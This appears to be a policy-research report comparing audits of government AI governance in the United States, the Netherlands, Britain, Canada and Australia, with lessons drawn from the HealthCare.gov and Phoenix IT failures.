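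The redefinition is also narrower than it first appears, and nothing in it conflicts with "governable". A military that refuses to let a vendor limit its lawful uses of a model can still test the model, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off. Measurement may be the greater threat to the older tasks. The strategy requires the department to judge new AI by its effect on the mission, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff will neglect whatever nobody measures, even if every principle remains in force.

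The department's other statements suggest that it has not abandoned responsible AI. CDAO still promises on its website to build trust by making systems "secure and responsible", and the Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address Responsible AI staffing. It might have refused if it had given up on the idea, but it agreed by email, which committed it to very little.

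An audit can't settle the matter, because GAO mostly compares an agency's conduct with goals set by Congress, the White House or the agency itself. In its staffing recommendation, GAO asks the Pentagon to do what the department's own "desired objectives for Responsible AI" require, but the Pentagon can scale back those objectives. If it formally dropped 15 of the 29 unfinished lines, its completion rate would rise from 55 to 71 percent without any further work, just as an agency's compliance rate rises when it relabels a system. If the department has changed its goal, the clearest evidence would be a public list of the lines it has dropped, with reasons.

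### How the IRS lost track of its tools

The IRS had 126 active AI use cases in its internal inventory in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Part of the increase is due to late recording, since 43 of the use cases began before August 2022 but entered the inventory in 2023 or later. Some tools give tax returns a risk score, and an official then decides whether to audit. Others answer taxpayers' questions and handled nearly 25 million sessions during the 2025 filing season.

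In 2024 the agency set up a team to manage AI oversight and check the quality of each inventory entry. It also required central reviews that varied with a system's risk. Between January and May 2025, the agency lost much of its AI staff. The research unit that houses the oversight team lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full or part time, about a tenth of the unit. The oversight team lost more than three quarters of its people, including contractors. Another AI team, under the chief technology officer, lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. In May and June the procurement office lost over 40 percent of its staff, although about 80 percent of the use cases involved a contract.

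The oversight team responded by suspending its quality reviews and accepting entries that gave only a tool's name, its contacts and the unit responsible, because officials preferred a partial entry to none. When GAO examined the inventory, it found a quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development.

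This is the clearest evidence for the capacity explanation in the three audits. The same team did the reviews when it had staff and stopped when it didn't. The comparison isn't perfect, because federal guidance changed in the same months. The IRS suspended its separate central reviews in March 2025 because of that change, and it may have relaxed the entries partly for the same reason. Lack of staff also can't explain why the submission form let people leave important fields empty. GAO pointed out that the IRS could simply make those fields mandatory.

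The staff cuts may also damage the models. Officials expect the IRS to audit fewer taxpayers, and the agency uses audit results to train and update its risk models. With too few results, it cannot tell whether a model still picks the right returns, even if staff have time to check. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for choosing returns to audit because it may no longer have enough auditors.

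### Missing from the inventory

The IRS also left some tools out of its inventory, and capacity doesn't explain why. The inventory omitted the AI, including biometric technology, that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me was using AI. Also missing were several tools that the agency's criminal investigators use to gather information online when building cases.

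The people responsible for the missing tools knew that the IRS had a process for overseeing AI but didn't know it applied to products they had bought. The criminal investigators also said that they had found OMB's 2024 instructions on commercial tools unclear, and that they may have left some tools out to avoid revealing methods to outsiders. GAO suggested listing sensitive tools in general terms and keeping a more detailed list for law enforcement. The investigators planned to add seven use cases.

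No single office had all the information, because the oversight team knew the rule, procurement staff held the contracts, and separate business units ran the tools. As of May 2025, the procurement office had not reviewed all existing contracts for AI. Its staff ran some keyword searches, and an official who tested the method thought it was feasible. The IRS also had software, listed in the AI inventory, that could search the full text of its contracts.

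The same separation led to duplicate tools. Five business units had at least six tools from different vendors for extracting data from paper tax forms. Two units had each developed a tool to find possible audit issues on the same form, and officials told GAO that they might have saved the effort had they known about each other's tools. The units therefore had their own reason to keep a good inventory, but they saw it only after building the duplicates.

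This part of the case supports decentralization as an explanation, although a central rule existed and nobody had resisted it. The agency said its approach to oversight had always prioritized innovation and meeting the units' needs quickly.

### Tests without records

In September 2026 the IRS's inspector general reviewed five of the agency's AI use cases. One had documents describing how staff had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents (Bracken 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Yet managers and data scientists said in interviews that they had checked the data.

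If staff did the checks without documenting them, this is the opposite of decoupling. The missing records still matter, because colleagues can't repeat a check that nobody described, and the agency had just lost many of the people who might have remembered. Without records, an auditor also can't tell a thorough check from a quick look at a spreadsheet.

The inspector general found that the research unit's managers "did not prioritize" documenting or standardizing the checks, although they agreed that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk. Staff shortages and weak incentives could both explain this. A unit that has lost a tenth of its staff will drop whatever seems least urgent, including documentation that nobody asks for. The inspector general recommended standard procedures, and managers replied that they had already adopted them. The IRS said it would complete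 impact assessments of its deployed high-impact systems in November 2026, about seven months after OMB's deadline.

### A real loan fraud model

In January 2026, the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analysis company, for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. In September, the agency's inspector general issued an advisory that described the pilot and reported that SBA had not convened its AI governance board or finished the board's charter. SBA also had no complete AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI. The pilot was not in its AI inventory.

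The inspector general believed that the pilot was high-impact. According to FedScoop, SBA managers replied that it did not qualify, even though the model would flag loans as potentially fraudulent. They could defend this position with the personnel office's reasoning about hiring tools if a person investigates every flag and decides independently. The IRS describes its own risk scores similarly. But OMB presumes that such uses are high-impact, so the agency had to rebut that presumption in writing. Without a process for identifying high-impact uses, managers would have had little guidance on how to do so.

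The effects could reach many people. SBA widened its use of the software in July, and *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reported that the agency had suspended over 150,000 borrowers in connection with $10 billion of suspected fraud. That figure covers the whole crackdown, so it doesn't show how many borrowers the software flagged. If 2 percent of the suspensions were mistaken, they would affect about 3,000 borrowers. Under the managers' classification, OMB's memo doesn't require SBA to offer those borrowers a timely human review.

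SBA's choice of label fits the incentive explanation, because that label requires less work. SBA could also have sought the exemption for small pilots, but that requires a certificate, and arguing that a tool isn't high-impact doesn't. Still, one label is weak evidence of motive, and an agency with no procedure might have chosen the same label through inexperience.

The SBA's broader record suggests neglect. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published no AI inventory for 2021 through 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development. Yet according to FedScoop, the agency had deployed a machine-learning tool against pandemic loan fraud as early as 2021 and had since discontinued it. Managers told the SBA's inspector general that they had concentrated on computing infrastructure and network reliability during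 the past year. Those needed attention too. In a separate review, the inspector general's office rated the agency's information security below the required level in nine of ten areas, because the agency had written policies but did not consistently carry them out.

SBA therefore seems to have a general weakness in following federal rules on technology, which favors the capacity explanation. It is also much smaller than the Pentagon and needs fewer approvals, yet its AI governance was further behind, which in this comparison counts against decentralization as the main cause. But SBA had the capacity to buy the fraud software and extend its use within six months. Managers are likely to put their effort where the results are visible, and SBA announces suspected fraud in billions of dollars, while nobody publishes the number of honest borrowers it has suspended.

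### What agencies did after the audits

Agencies agreed with almost everything the auditors recommended, so agreement says little. Their later actions are more informative.

| Audit | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO on the Pentagon, 2022 | Review the AI strategy regularly | Done; guidance of March 2024 sets a yearly review |
| Pentagon inspector general, 2024 | Two recommendations on CDAO's governance | One closed at publication; department accepted the other |
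| GAO on the Pentagon, 2023 | Define the AI workforce and set a timeline | Open |
| GAO on the IRS, June 2025 | List the AI that ID.me uses | IRS began adding two entries |
| GAO on the IRS, March 2026 | Clarify policy on contracted and law enforcement AI | IRS changed the policy before publication; guidance to staff outstanding |
| GAO on SBA, May 2026 | Set procedures for AI inventories | Inspector general asked for much the same in September |
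| SBA inspector general, September 2026 | Six recommendations, including convening the board | Accepted; SBA must still show evidence |
| GAO on the Pentagon, October 2026 | Charter the council; address staffing | Accepted; both open |

The agencies mostly changed documents. GAO closed its 2022 recommendation on the Pentagon's strategy after the department wrote down a process for reviewing the strategy annually. The January 2026 strategy replaced that strategy's priorities, so the improvement may have been short-lived. By contrast, the Pentagon estimated that it would finish defining its AI workforce by the end of March 2027, more than three years after GAO recommended it. The department said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

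A few people can carry out a recommendation to revise a policy in a few weeks, while a recommendation about staff competes with every other use of the same money. The capacity explanation would therefore predict this pattern. So would the power explanation, since policies are the easiest thing for an auditor to inspect. The IRS entries for ID.me are a modest exception, because they make the people who oversee AI aware of a system that handles taxpayers' biometric data.

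Some changes came while the audits were still under way. GAO began its Pentagon audit in September 2024 and was surveying components when the council resumed in August 2025. The IRS issued its clearer policy in February 2026, while it had GAO's draft report. Officials may have acted because they knew auditors were looking, but CDAO also moved to a new part of the department in August 2025, and the IRS had to update its policies for OMB anyway. Separating the effect of the audits from these other causes would require comparing audited agencies with similar unaudited ones.

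### What auditors can't obtain

Much of what GAO learned about the Pentagon came from officials' own statements, including the number of filled posts, the reasons for the council's lapse and the total of 378 use cases. These admissions are credible because they are unflattering, but officials would not have volunteered problems they wanted to hide.

Federal law gives GAO a right to agency records and allows it to sue for them. In 2002 GAO sued for the records of an energy task force that Vice President Cheney had led, and a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO was entitled to them. Congress confirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017. But a lawsuit takes too long to be much use to an auditor who needs a system's test results for a report due this year. The law also doesn't require officials to be helpful, and in 2025 OMB officials declined to meet GAO's auditors.

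Inspectors general can more easily question the people who run a system, which is how the SBA advisory came to describe a pilot missing from the public inventory. But questioning staff can't make up for records that nobody created. For four of the five IRS use cases, the inspector general was in much the same position as an auditor who had been refused test results, and could only report what the staff remembered.

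## Audits of government AI outside the United States

American agencies went through two changes of president between 2020 and 2025, followed by shutdowns and staff cuts that interrupted much of their work. If these disruptions caused most of the implementation gap, governments without them should have a smaller gap. Auditors or members of parliament have examined government AI in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia, and Canada has had a compulsory assessment for automated decisions for longer than any of them.

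### What 70 Dutch organizations reported

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which audits the central government, asked 70 public organizations whose work affects citizens or businesses to list their AI systems. They had to include systems in use, current experiments and experiments from the previous five years, and to answer questions about each system's purpose, results and risks. All 70 replied, although three ministries answered together, so the results cover 69. The auditors followed up on blank answers and interviewed staff at 11 organizations, but they did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. The court published the results in October 2024 as *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, a short type of study that contains no judgments or recommendations.

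The organizations reported 433 systems. They were using 120 and experimenting with 167, had ended 141, and did not know the status of the other five. The main findings cover different subsets of these systems.

| Finding | Systems | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in the public algorithm register | 22 (5%) | 433 reported, including ended systems |
| Has no documented risk assessment | 81 (28%) | 287 in use or on trial |
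| Organization doesn't know whether it has one | 74 (26%) | 287 in use or on trial |
| Organization considers it high-risk | 30 (10%) | 287 in use or on trial |
| Organization doesn't know whether it meets expectations | 42 (35%) | 120 in use |

The court's best-known finding is that organizations had not weighed the opportunities of more than half their systems against the risks. That figure combines the second and third rows, so the true share could be as low as 28 percent. Most of the 287 systems were experiments, and several organizations planned to assess the risks only before putting a system into regular use. Waiting is reasonable for a prototype that nobody relies on, but less so for a trial that selects real people for inspection. It also cannot explain the whole gap, because organizations had made no assessment for a third of the systems they themselves considered high-risk.

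The 5 percent figure needs a similar correction, because many of the 433 systems had ended and organizations didn't have to register all the others. Even if all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register would still lack 98 of them, or 82 percent.

In the interviews, organizations blamed shortages of staff and expertise, poor data and unsuitable IT platforms. One complained that developers spent so much time accounting for their systems that they had little left to build them. Organizations also had no common method for assessing risk. They named about two dozen instruments, from privacy reviews to a cloud checklist and a business case, and some did not know when an assessment was good enough. A small organization needs more capacity to choose or invent a method than to fill in a form, so the center could have eased the staff shortage by supplying a standard form, without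 hiring anyone for the organizations.

The organizations judged that 82 of the 141 systems they had ended had performed as expected or better. They ended some of these because they lacked the staff to develop them further. They kept 42 systems whose performance they could not judge, partly because nobody had set goals beforehand. Bromley and Powell's means–ends decoupling could easily arise here, since an organization can assess a system's risks properly and still not know whether the system is useful.

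### The temptation of a low-risk label

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI into four risk classes. It bans systems with unacceptable risk and puts strict requirements on high-risk ones. Users of limited-risk systems must be told that they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems carry no further duties. In the Dutch survey, organizations estimated the class of each system themselves. They rated 155 systems minimal-risk, 60 limited-risk and 30 high-risk, and did not know the class of 42.

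In the Netherlands Court of Audit's news release *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, vice president Ewout Irrgang warned that organizations had "an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk" and called for some form of oversight. The warning follows from how the law works, but the auditors did not check whether any system's label was wrong. In a presentation the following month, *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), the court said only that there "might be" such an incentive.

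Under the act, most duties fall on whoever develops a system, so organizations should be most tempted to choose a low label for systems they build themselves. In the survey, however, they rated 17 of their 115 in-house systems (15 percent) as high-risk, compared with 13 of the other 172 (8 percent). This is weak evidence against a simple incentive explanation, because bought software probably includes more ordinary office tools.

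Confusion explains at least some of the risk labels. Three organizations had systems for comparing fingerprints, and one labeled its system minimal-risk, another limited-risk and the third high-risk. All three could be right, because the class depends on how an organization uses the system. But several organizations told the auditors that their labels were provisional, and one expected to change some of them when it classified its systems properly.

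Putting a system in a lower risk class also saved no work in 2024, because the duties for high-risk systems had not begun. The auditors gave August 2026 as the starting date for new systems and August 2030 for those already in government use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest. The temptation to choose a lower class should grow as the duties approach, so a second survey could test Irrgang's warning better than the first. If organizations then moved many systems down a class without changing how they used them, incentives would be the likely reason. The survey could also check whether organizations had registered all AI with a significant impact by the national deadline, the end of 2025.

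### Britain's public records

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, is a template on which British public bodies explain what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it and how it affects decisions. The records go on a government website. The standard covers complex statistical models as well as AI. It was voluntary at first, and in March 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, found that few bodies used it. The government made it mandatory for central departments that year.

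Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that public bodies had published 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them in the previous 12 months. They had therefore published only six in the standard's first two and a half years.

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
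| April 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | 136 |

The increase after the standard became mandatory is the clearest change over time in any of the four countries. It probably had several causes, because the Government Digital Service, the central digital office, also helped public bodies write their records, and departments were adopting more AI. But the mandate and central help together seem to have achieved much more than a voluntary template.

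The April figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, and the August one from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*. Tesseract collected the 136 records, which came from 73 public bodies, none with more than six. Publication had slowed from about six new records a month to fewer than three, possibly because of the government's target. According to the timeline in Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, departments met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year. A department could meet that target without publishing records for tools it had overlooked or had bought after March. The target also left out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent organizations that run many public services, although the standard is mandatory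 for those that deal with the public.

In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that there is no mechanism for counting every AI tool that departments use, so nobody can calculate what share of tools the 136 records cover. He also explained that the government enforces the standard through funding, without a law. Before a team receives money for an in-scope tool, it must commit to publishing a record. This is a stronger incentive than anything in the American order of 2020 because the team wants the money. However, the team only has to promise a record, and a tool that needs no new money may avoid the check.

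The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by members of parliament who scrutinize public spending, criticized the slow start. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported that only 18 of the 33 records published by January 2025 came from central government bodies, which by then had to follow the standard.

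The committee linked the slow progress on AI to a lack of capacity. About half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, and its technical architects earned 35 percent less than those in private companies. Of the 72 outdated IT systems the government considered riskiest, 21 still had no money for repairs. But officials admitted that departments had too often spent repair money on other things, so the departments' own decisions caused part of the funding shortage. Like GAO in the United States, the committee found that the government had no systematic way of collecting lessons from AI pilots.

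The committee was "seriously concerned" that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads this work, had too little leverage over the rest of government. It suggested placing a senior officer from the Government Digital Service in every department. In May 2026 the department's top official, Emran Mian, wrote to the committee to postpone most of the remaining work, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). A method for measuring the cost of outdated systems, due in January 2026, moved to the autumn because the department, which is supposed to press others on AI, itself needed time to find the resources. Two recommendations meant to give digital leaders more influence moved from June to December. The department had completed its answer on skills and remained committed to the rest.

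### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to prepare. It comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments. The directive covers systems that assist or replace officials who make decisions about people. That is broader than the American test of whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, and it would be hard to argue that the directive does not cover a fraud score shown to a loan analyst.

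A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before putting a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects, and the total score determines which of four levels the system falls into. Scores up to 25 percent of the maximum are level I, up to 50 percent level II, up to 75 percent level III, and anything higher level IV. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available points on a second set of questions, about safeguards, may reduce its risk score by 15 percent.

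Suppose a system for screening benefit claims scores 58 percent. That puts it on level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department has enough safeguards, such as consultation and data testing, the score drops to about 49 percent and the system moves to level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement. No other country's rules ease requirements so directly in return for safeguards. The formula also leaves officials less room to pick a label than a phrase like "principal basis" does. But the department answers the questions itself, and near a boundary a few generous answers are enough to change the level.

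By early 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario had counted about 300 AI tools in Canada's federal government, but departments had published only about 20 assessments. Not all of the tools needed one, because many do not help to decide anything about a person, and the directive exempts national security systems and systems built before April 2020 that departments have not changed. Finding out how many needed an assessment would require sorting the 300 tools by purpose and date.

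### Fourteen missing assessments in Australia

Australia published eight AI ethics principles in 2019. Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients for debts they did not owe, was a recent reason to take them seriously. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office published an audit of AI at the Australian Taxation Office, which was using 43 of its own AI models in May 2024. Most helped judge the risk that a taxpayer's claims were wrong. None made fully automated decisions about taxpayers, but 13 triggered automatic actions, such as sending messages or selecting cases for compliance checks.

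The tax office has its own data ethics principles, and since January 2022 it has required staff to complete a data ethics assessment for every new or significantly changed project. The auditors found that 32 of the 43 models, or 74 percent, had no completed assessment. Some models predated the requirement, so this figure is not an exact measure of noncompliance.

| Models | Number | Without an assessment |
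|---|---|---|
| Introduced after January 2022 | 22 | 12 |
| Older, but significantly changed since, according to the tax office | 2 | 2 |
| Older, and not significantly changed, according to the tax office | 19 | 18 |
| Total | 43 | 32 |

By the tax office's own interpretation, 24 models needed an assessment and 14 of them (58 percent) had none. The auditors thought the office had applied "significantly changed" too narrowly, since its guidance counts updates to a model or its data as significant changes. If all the older models had changed in that sense, the share lacking a required assessment would be 74 percent.

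Tax officials told the auditors that limited resources and other priorities had slowed their work on data governance. They had also known since August 2021 that the assessment form did not suit AI models, but did not release a better one until August 2024. Yet two completed assessments had been enough to cover 11 of the 43 models. At that rate, about six more would have covered the other 32, which had none, although less similar models might have needed separate forms. The team in charge kept a register of assessments but did not check whether staff had completed the required ones, which would have taken little time using the register and the list of models. A panel set up in 2021 to settle difficult ethical questions about data had still not met by April 2024.

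The auditors examined 14 models that the tax office had put into use since July 2023 and found no evidence that anyone regularly monitored their performance. The office planned to introduce monitoring across the organization by December 2026.

The tax office had no complete inventory of its AI either. In September 2024 it told the auditors that they had seen every use. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to search 36 million documents, starting in 2016. It had since retired those models, but in January 2025 it said it was using commercial software with AI for similar work. The IRS's oversight team had also missed AI in a product the agency bought.

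The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations. The outside audit cost about 893,000 Australian dollars. By June 2024, 56 Australian government bodies had reported using AI, and auditing them all at that price would cost about 50 million dollars. The audit office acknowledged that it still had to build the skills to test how AI tools work, so for now it mainly audits governance.

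The central rules have since become stricter. In 2024 the government required agencies to name an accountable official and publish a statement about their use of AI, and it updated the policy in December 2025. Agencies have responded unevenly, as shown by the APS AI Tracker, a website that uses an AI model to summarize changes in these statements. According to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, by March 2026 the financial regulator had a register of its AI uses and a process for assessing their impact, and had promised to report high-risk uses to the central digital agency. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, the social services department listed most of the requirements as still in development, with dates as late as December 2026.

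### Comparing the four countries

| Country | Rule | Legal force | Pressure to comply | Known shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU AI Act | Law, but high-risk duties had not started | Little in 2024 | No known risk assessment for 54% of systems in use or on trial |
| Britain | Transparency standard | Government policy | New money depends on a promise to publish | Unknown, because nobody counts the tools |
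| Canada | Directive on automated decisions | Internal rule for federal departments | Publication of each assessment | About 20 assessments and 300 tools, many of them outside the rule |
| Australia | Tax office's data ethics framework | The agency's own rule | Little; nobody checked | No assessment for 58% to 74% of the models that needed one |

The countries can't be ranked by the shortfalls in the last column, because each rule requires something different. Describing a tool for a British record is much easier than judging whether an Australian tax model is biased. The table therefore can't show whether a law works better than a policy, particularly because the only law in it had barely started to apply.

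The gap also exists outside the United States. Australia's tax office missed its assessments without the shutdown or change of president that US agencies went through. Britain is a weaker test of whether political disruption matters, because its government changed in July 2024 and its digital offices then moved to another department.

The Australian case is also evidence that AI principles can fail to change practice even when authority is not split between agencies. The tax office wrote the ethics rule, owned the models and employed the people who built them, but staff still skipped most of the assessments. Decentralization inside the office may have contributed, since the auditors found that responsibility for individual models was unclear.

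Organizations in the three countries with an audit or inquiry blamed a shortage of staff or skills. They are well placed to know, but this is also the easiest explanation to give an auditor, and they are unlikely to say that managers saw no benefit in following a rule. The tax office was missing only a small number of forms, which suggests that capacity was only part of the problem there.

Weak checking also recurs in these studies. Dutch auditors accepted the organizations' answers without verifying them, British departments decided which of their tools were in scope, and the Australian ethics team did not look for missing assessments. The studies don't show that weak checking causes the gap, because none of them includes a group of agencies that followed the rules well, and checking may be just as weak among such agencies. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, and Ordnance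 Survey, its mapping agency, may be candidates for such a group, as British officials praised their technical skills. If auditors compared them with less skilled agencies that face the same rules and the same lack of checks, a large difference in compliance would support the capacity explanation.

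## What large government IT failures show

Auditors of government AI have mostly found missing documents, and they can seldom tell what the public lost as a result. Investigators of failed computer systems can learn more, because the damage has already happened and they can read officials' emails and ask what they knew at the time. HealthCare.gov in the United States, Canada's Phoenix payroll system and Australia's Robodebt scheme did not depend on AI. But in all three cases, officials set aside practices that they already knew and that AI principles now call for, such as testing a system before use, assessing its risks and acting on reports of problems.

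### HealthCare.gov and its 18 warnings

HealthCare.gov is the website where Americans whose states have no site of their own buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency within HHS, opened it on October 1, 2013. The site began to fail within two hours, and only six people chose a plan that day.

The department's inspector general interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents to find out why. Its case study, HHS OIG (2017), emphasizes the lack of a leader most. Policy staff worked in one division of CMS, technical staff in another and contract officers in a third. When investigators asked which division had led the project, staff named four different ones. CMS awarded 60 contracts but hired no systems integrator to make sure that the separately built parts worked together. Its technical leaders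 believed that CMS was doing this job itself, but staff later admitted that few people there had done it on such a scale.

The contractors were also building to a design that kept changing. CMS did not decide which benefits insurance plans had to include until February 2013, and it did not settle its single application form for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, until June. CGI Federal, the company building the core of the site, had been reporting since February 2012 that late decisions were delaying its work. By August 2013, CMS and its contractors knew they would not finish testing before the launch.

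CMS received 18 detailed, documented warnings about HealthCare.gov between July 2011 and July 2013. An outside firm that reviewed the code sent its reports only to technical staff. Management consultants presented theirs only to senior officials, and the agency's chief technician on the project never learned what they had found. The most common advice was to put one person in charge and stop revising policy. In early 2013 CMS put its chief operating officer in charge, in addition to an already large job, and did not formally announce the appointment. Outsiders checked HealthCare.gov far more closely than anyone has checked most government AI, but each report reached only some of the people who needed it.

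The CMS administrator or the Secretary of HHS could have pressed for a later launch of HealthCare.gov. The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014, but let the Secretary set the enrollment period, although some staff wrongly believed that Congress had fixed the October date. Nobody in CMS's leadership formally discussed a delay. A delay would have broken a public commitment by the White House, and some officials feared that it would encourage Congress to repeal the act. CMS had delayed a launch before, when it opened the website for Medicare's drug plans three weeks late. HealthCare.gov did not work well until December 1, so the public still waited two months for a working site.

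The contractor had little to lose either. CMS had agreed to pay CGI Federal's costs plus a fixed fee, so it also paid for the hours the company spent correcting its own defects. GAO told Congress that CMS had withheld about $267,000, roughly 2 percent of the $12.5 million in fees. The contract's estimated value rose from $58 million to $207 million. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) concluded that CMS had started the work without effective planning or oversight.

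One comparison within the HealthCare.gov project supports the capacity explanation. CMS told two contractors to use the same unfamiliar database software. The company building the data hub, which passes information between agencies, hired enough specialists from the software's vendor and did not report the same trouble. CGI Federal never had enough specialists, according to both CMS and the vendor. But a single manager with authority over both contracts would have been well placed to notice the difference, and on the whole HealthCare.gov fits the decentralization explanation best. The separate units were divisions of one agency, so this problem can occur within a single department.

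### Two months of repair

On October 22, three weeks after the launch, HHS appointed an experienced federal manager to oversee the repair. The government's chief technology officer recruited a small group of engineers from private companies. CMS hired the company that had built the data hub as systems integrator and moved the work to one command center, where staff took on tasks according to their skills, regardless of employer. The board that was supposed to approve software changes had often cancelled its meetings before the launch but now met daily.

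The team also had to buy basic monitoring tools. Before the launch, each contractor could watch only its own part of the system. One engineer recalled that the team often learned from CNN whether the site was working. The site was available 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month. By the end of March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

The repair team kept most of the existing code and, until early 2014, the same main contractor. This suggests that the original staff could have built a working site under better management. One CMS official thought the agency had "needed an organizational surge" rather than a technological one. But CMS also added staff, computing capacity and money at the same time, so the effect of better management is hard to isolate. The failure was front-page news, and every official involved now had the same reason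 to fix it. Several layers of managers gave directions during the repair, which might have caused confusion, yet the people the inspector general interviewed reported few problems. A shared goal may therefore have mattered as much as a clear chain of command.

CMS kept some of the new habits. For the second enrollment period, managers cut about half of the features that staff had requested and set a date, October 7, 2014, after which programmers could change the code only to fix problems found in testing. In 2013 they had started cutting features less than two months before the launch. Bowen had named dropping parts of a policy as one way to get the rest carried out, and at CMS this worked much better when managers did it early.

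### Phoenix, delivered on budget

In 2009 the Canadian government decided to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible, bought commercial payroll software and hired IBM to adapt it into a new system named Phoenix. The government also abolished the posts of about 1,200 pay advisors, who processed pay and corrected errors in 46 departments. It replaced them with 460 advisors at a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year.

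In spring 2012 IBM told the department that building Phoenix would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the three executives in charge did not ask for more money. Instead, they removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, assigned fewer people, and shortened the time between the two launches from seven months to two. In June 2015 they cancelled the only pilot because the system had major defects and they had no time to reschedule it. The pilot was meant to reveal such defects, and finding them beforehand was a reason to delay the launch.

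Auditors examined 111 of the 984 functions that the department had considered necessary at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the other 81 had failed a test and had not been retested. About four in ten of the functions examined were therefore missing or known to be faulty.

The plan for the pay center relied on each advisor handling many more employee files.

| Stage | Files per advisor | Files that 460 advisors could handle |
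|---|---|---|
| Before centralization | 184 | 85,000 |
| Expected after centralization | 200 | 92,000 |
| Known to the department in July 2015 | 150 | 69,000 |
| Expected after Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 |

The auditors attribute the low figure of 150 files per advisor largely to a lack of training and experience, because many of the old advisors had not moved to Miramichi. At that rate the center would have needed about 1,230 advisors for 184,000 files, roughly as many posts as the government had just abolished. The executives did not hire more people or revise the forecast, and they doubled the center's load when Phoenix began.

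The Canadian government launched its Phoenix pay system in February and April 2016. The department took four months to recognize that it had a serious problem, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). About 30 percent of employees had an error in their pay in early April 2016, and 51 percent did a year later. At the pay center, unprocessed requests rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. The queue had more than doubled in the year before the launch, partly because departments were still transferring files, and the loss of experienced staff probably contributed too. Comparing the 46 departments the pay center served with the 55 that kept their own advisors would help separate the effects of losing staff from those of the software, but the auditors had no count of unprocessed requests for the 55.

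### Nobody outside the project had a veto

Many people knew Phoenix was not ready. Just before a briefing on January 29, 2016, 14 departments and agencies reported serious concerns, such as failed tests and poor training. The department told the officials at the briefing that it had solved these problems or had ways around them. The committee holding the briefing could only advise. On February 11 the consulting firm Gartner, which another part of the government had hired, recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider Gartner's report before the launch.

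The deputy minister, the department's top official, also received information about Phoenix only from the project's executives, who told him a week after the Gartner report that everything was ready. The department had planned four internal audits of the project and carried out none. It did commission an outside review, but the executives approved the questions and the list of interviewees, all of whom were project staff. The reviewers concluded that Phoenix could go ahead, although they had recorded serious concerns about security and contingency plans.

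Another check failed in the way Power describes. Departments filled in readiness checklists, and the project team turned these into a dashboard that showed every department as ready. When the auditors read the checklists, they found warnings that hundreds of employees might be paid the wrong amount or not at all. The department couldn't explain how it had calculated some of the dashboard's measures.

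Postponing the launch would have meant asking for more money, giving up some of the promised savings and finding staff to run the old system. Covering the shortfall in the building budget would have cost $119 million, and a year's lost savings another $70 million. In June 2025 a senior official put the cost of fixing the pay problems at more than $5 billion, according to infonews.ca's *Auditor general to study the modernization of the federal pay system*. At those figures, a $189 million delay would have been worthwhile if it had cut the chance of such a failure by about four percentage points. Nobody could have known the $5 billion figure in 2016, and running the old system for longer would have made the delay more expensive. But the executives would have had to make the embarrassing request for money themselves, whereas the failure mostly hurt taxpayers and unpaid employees.

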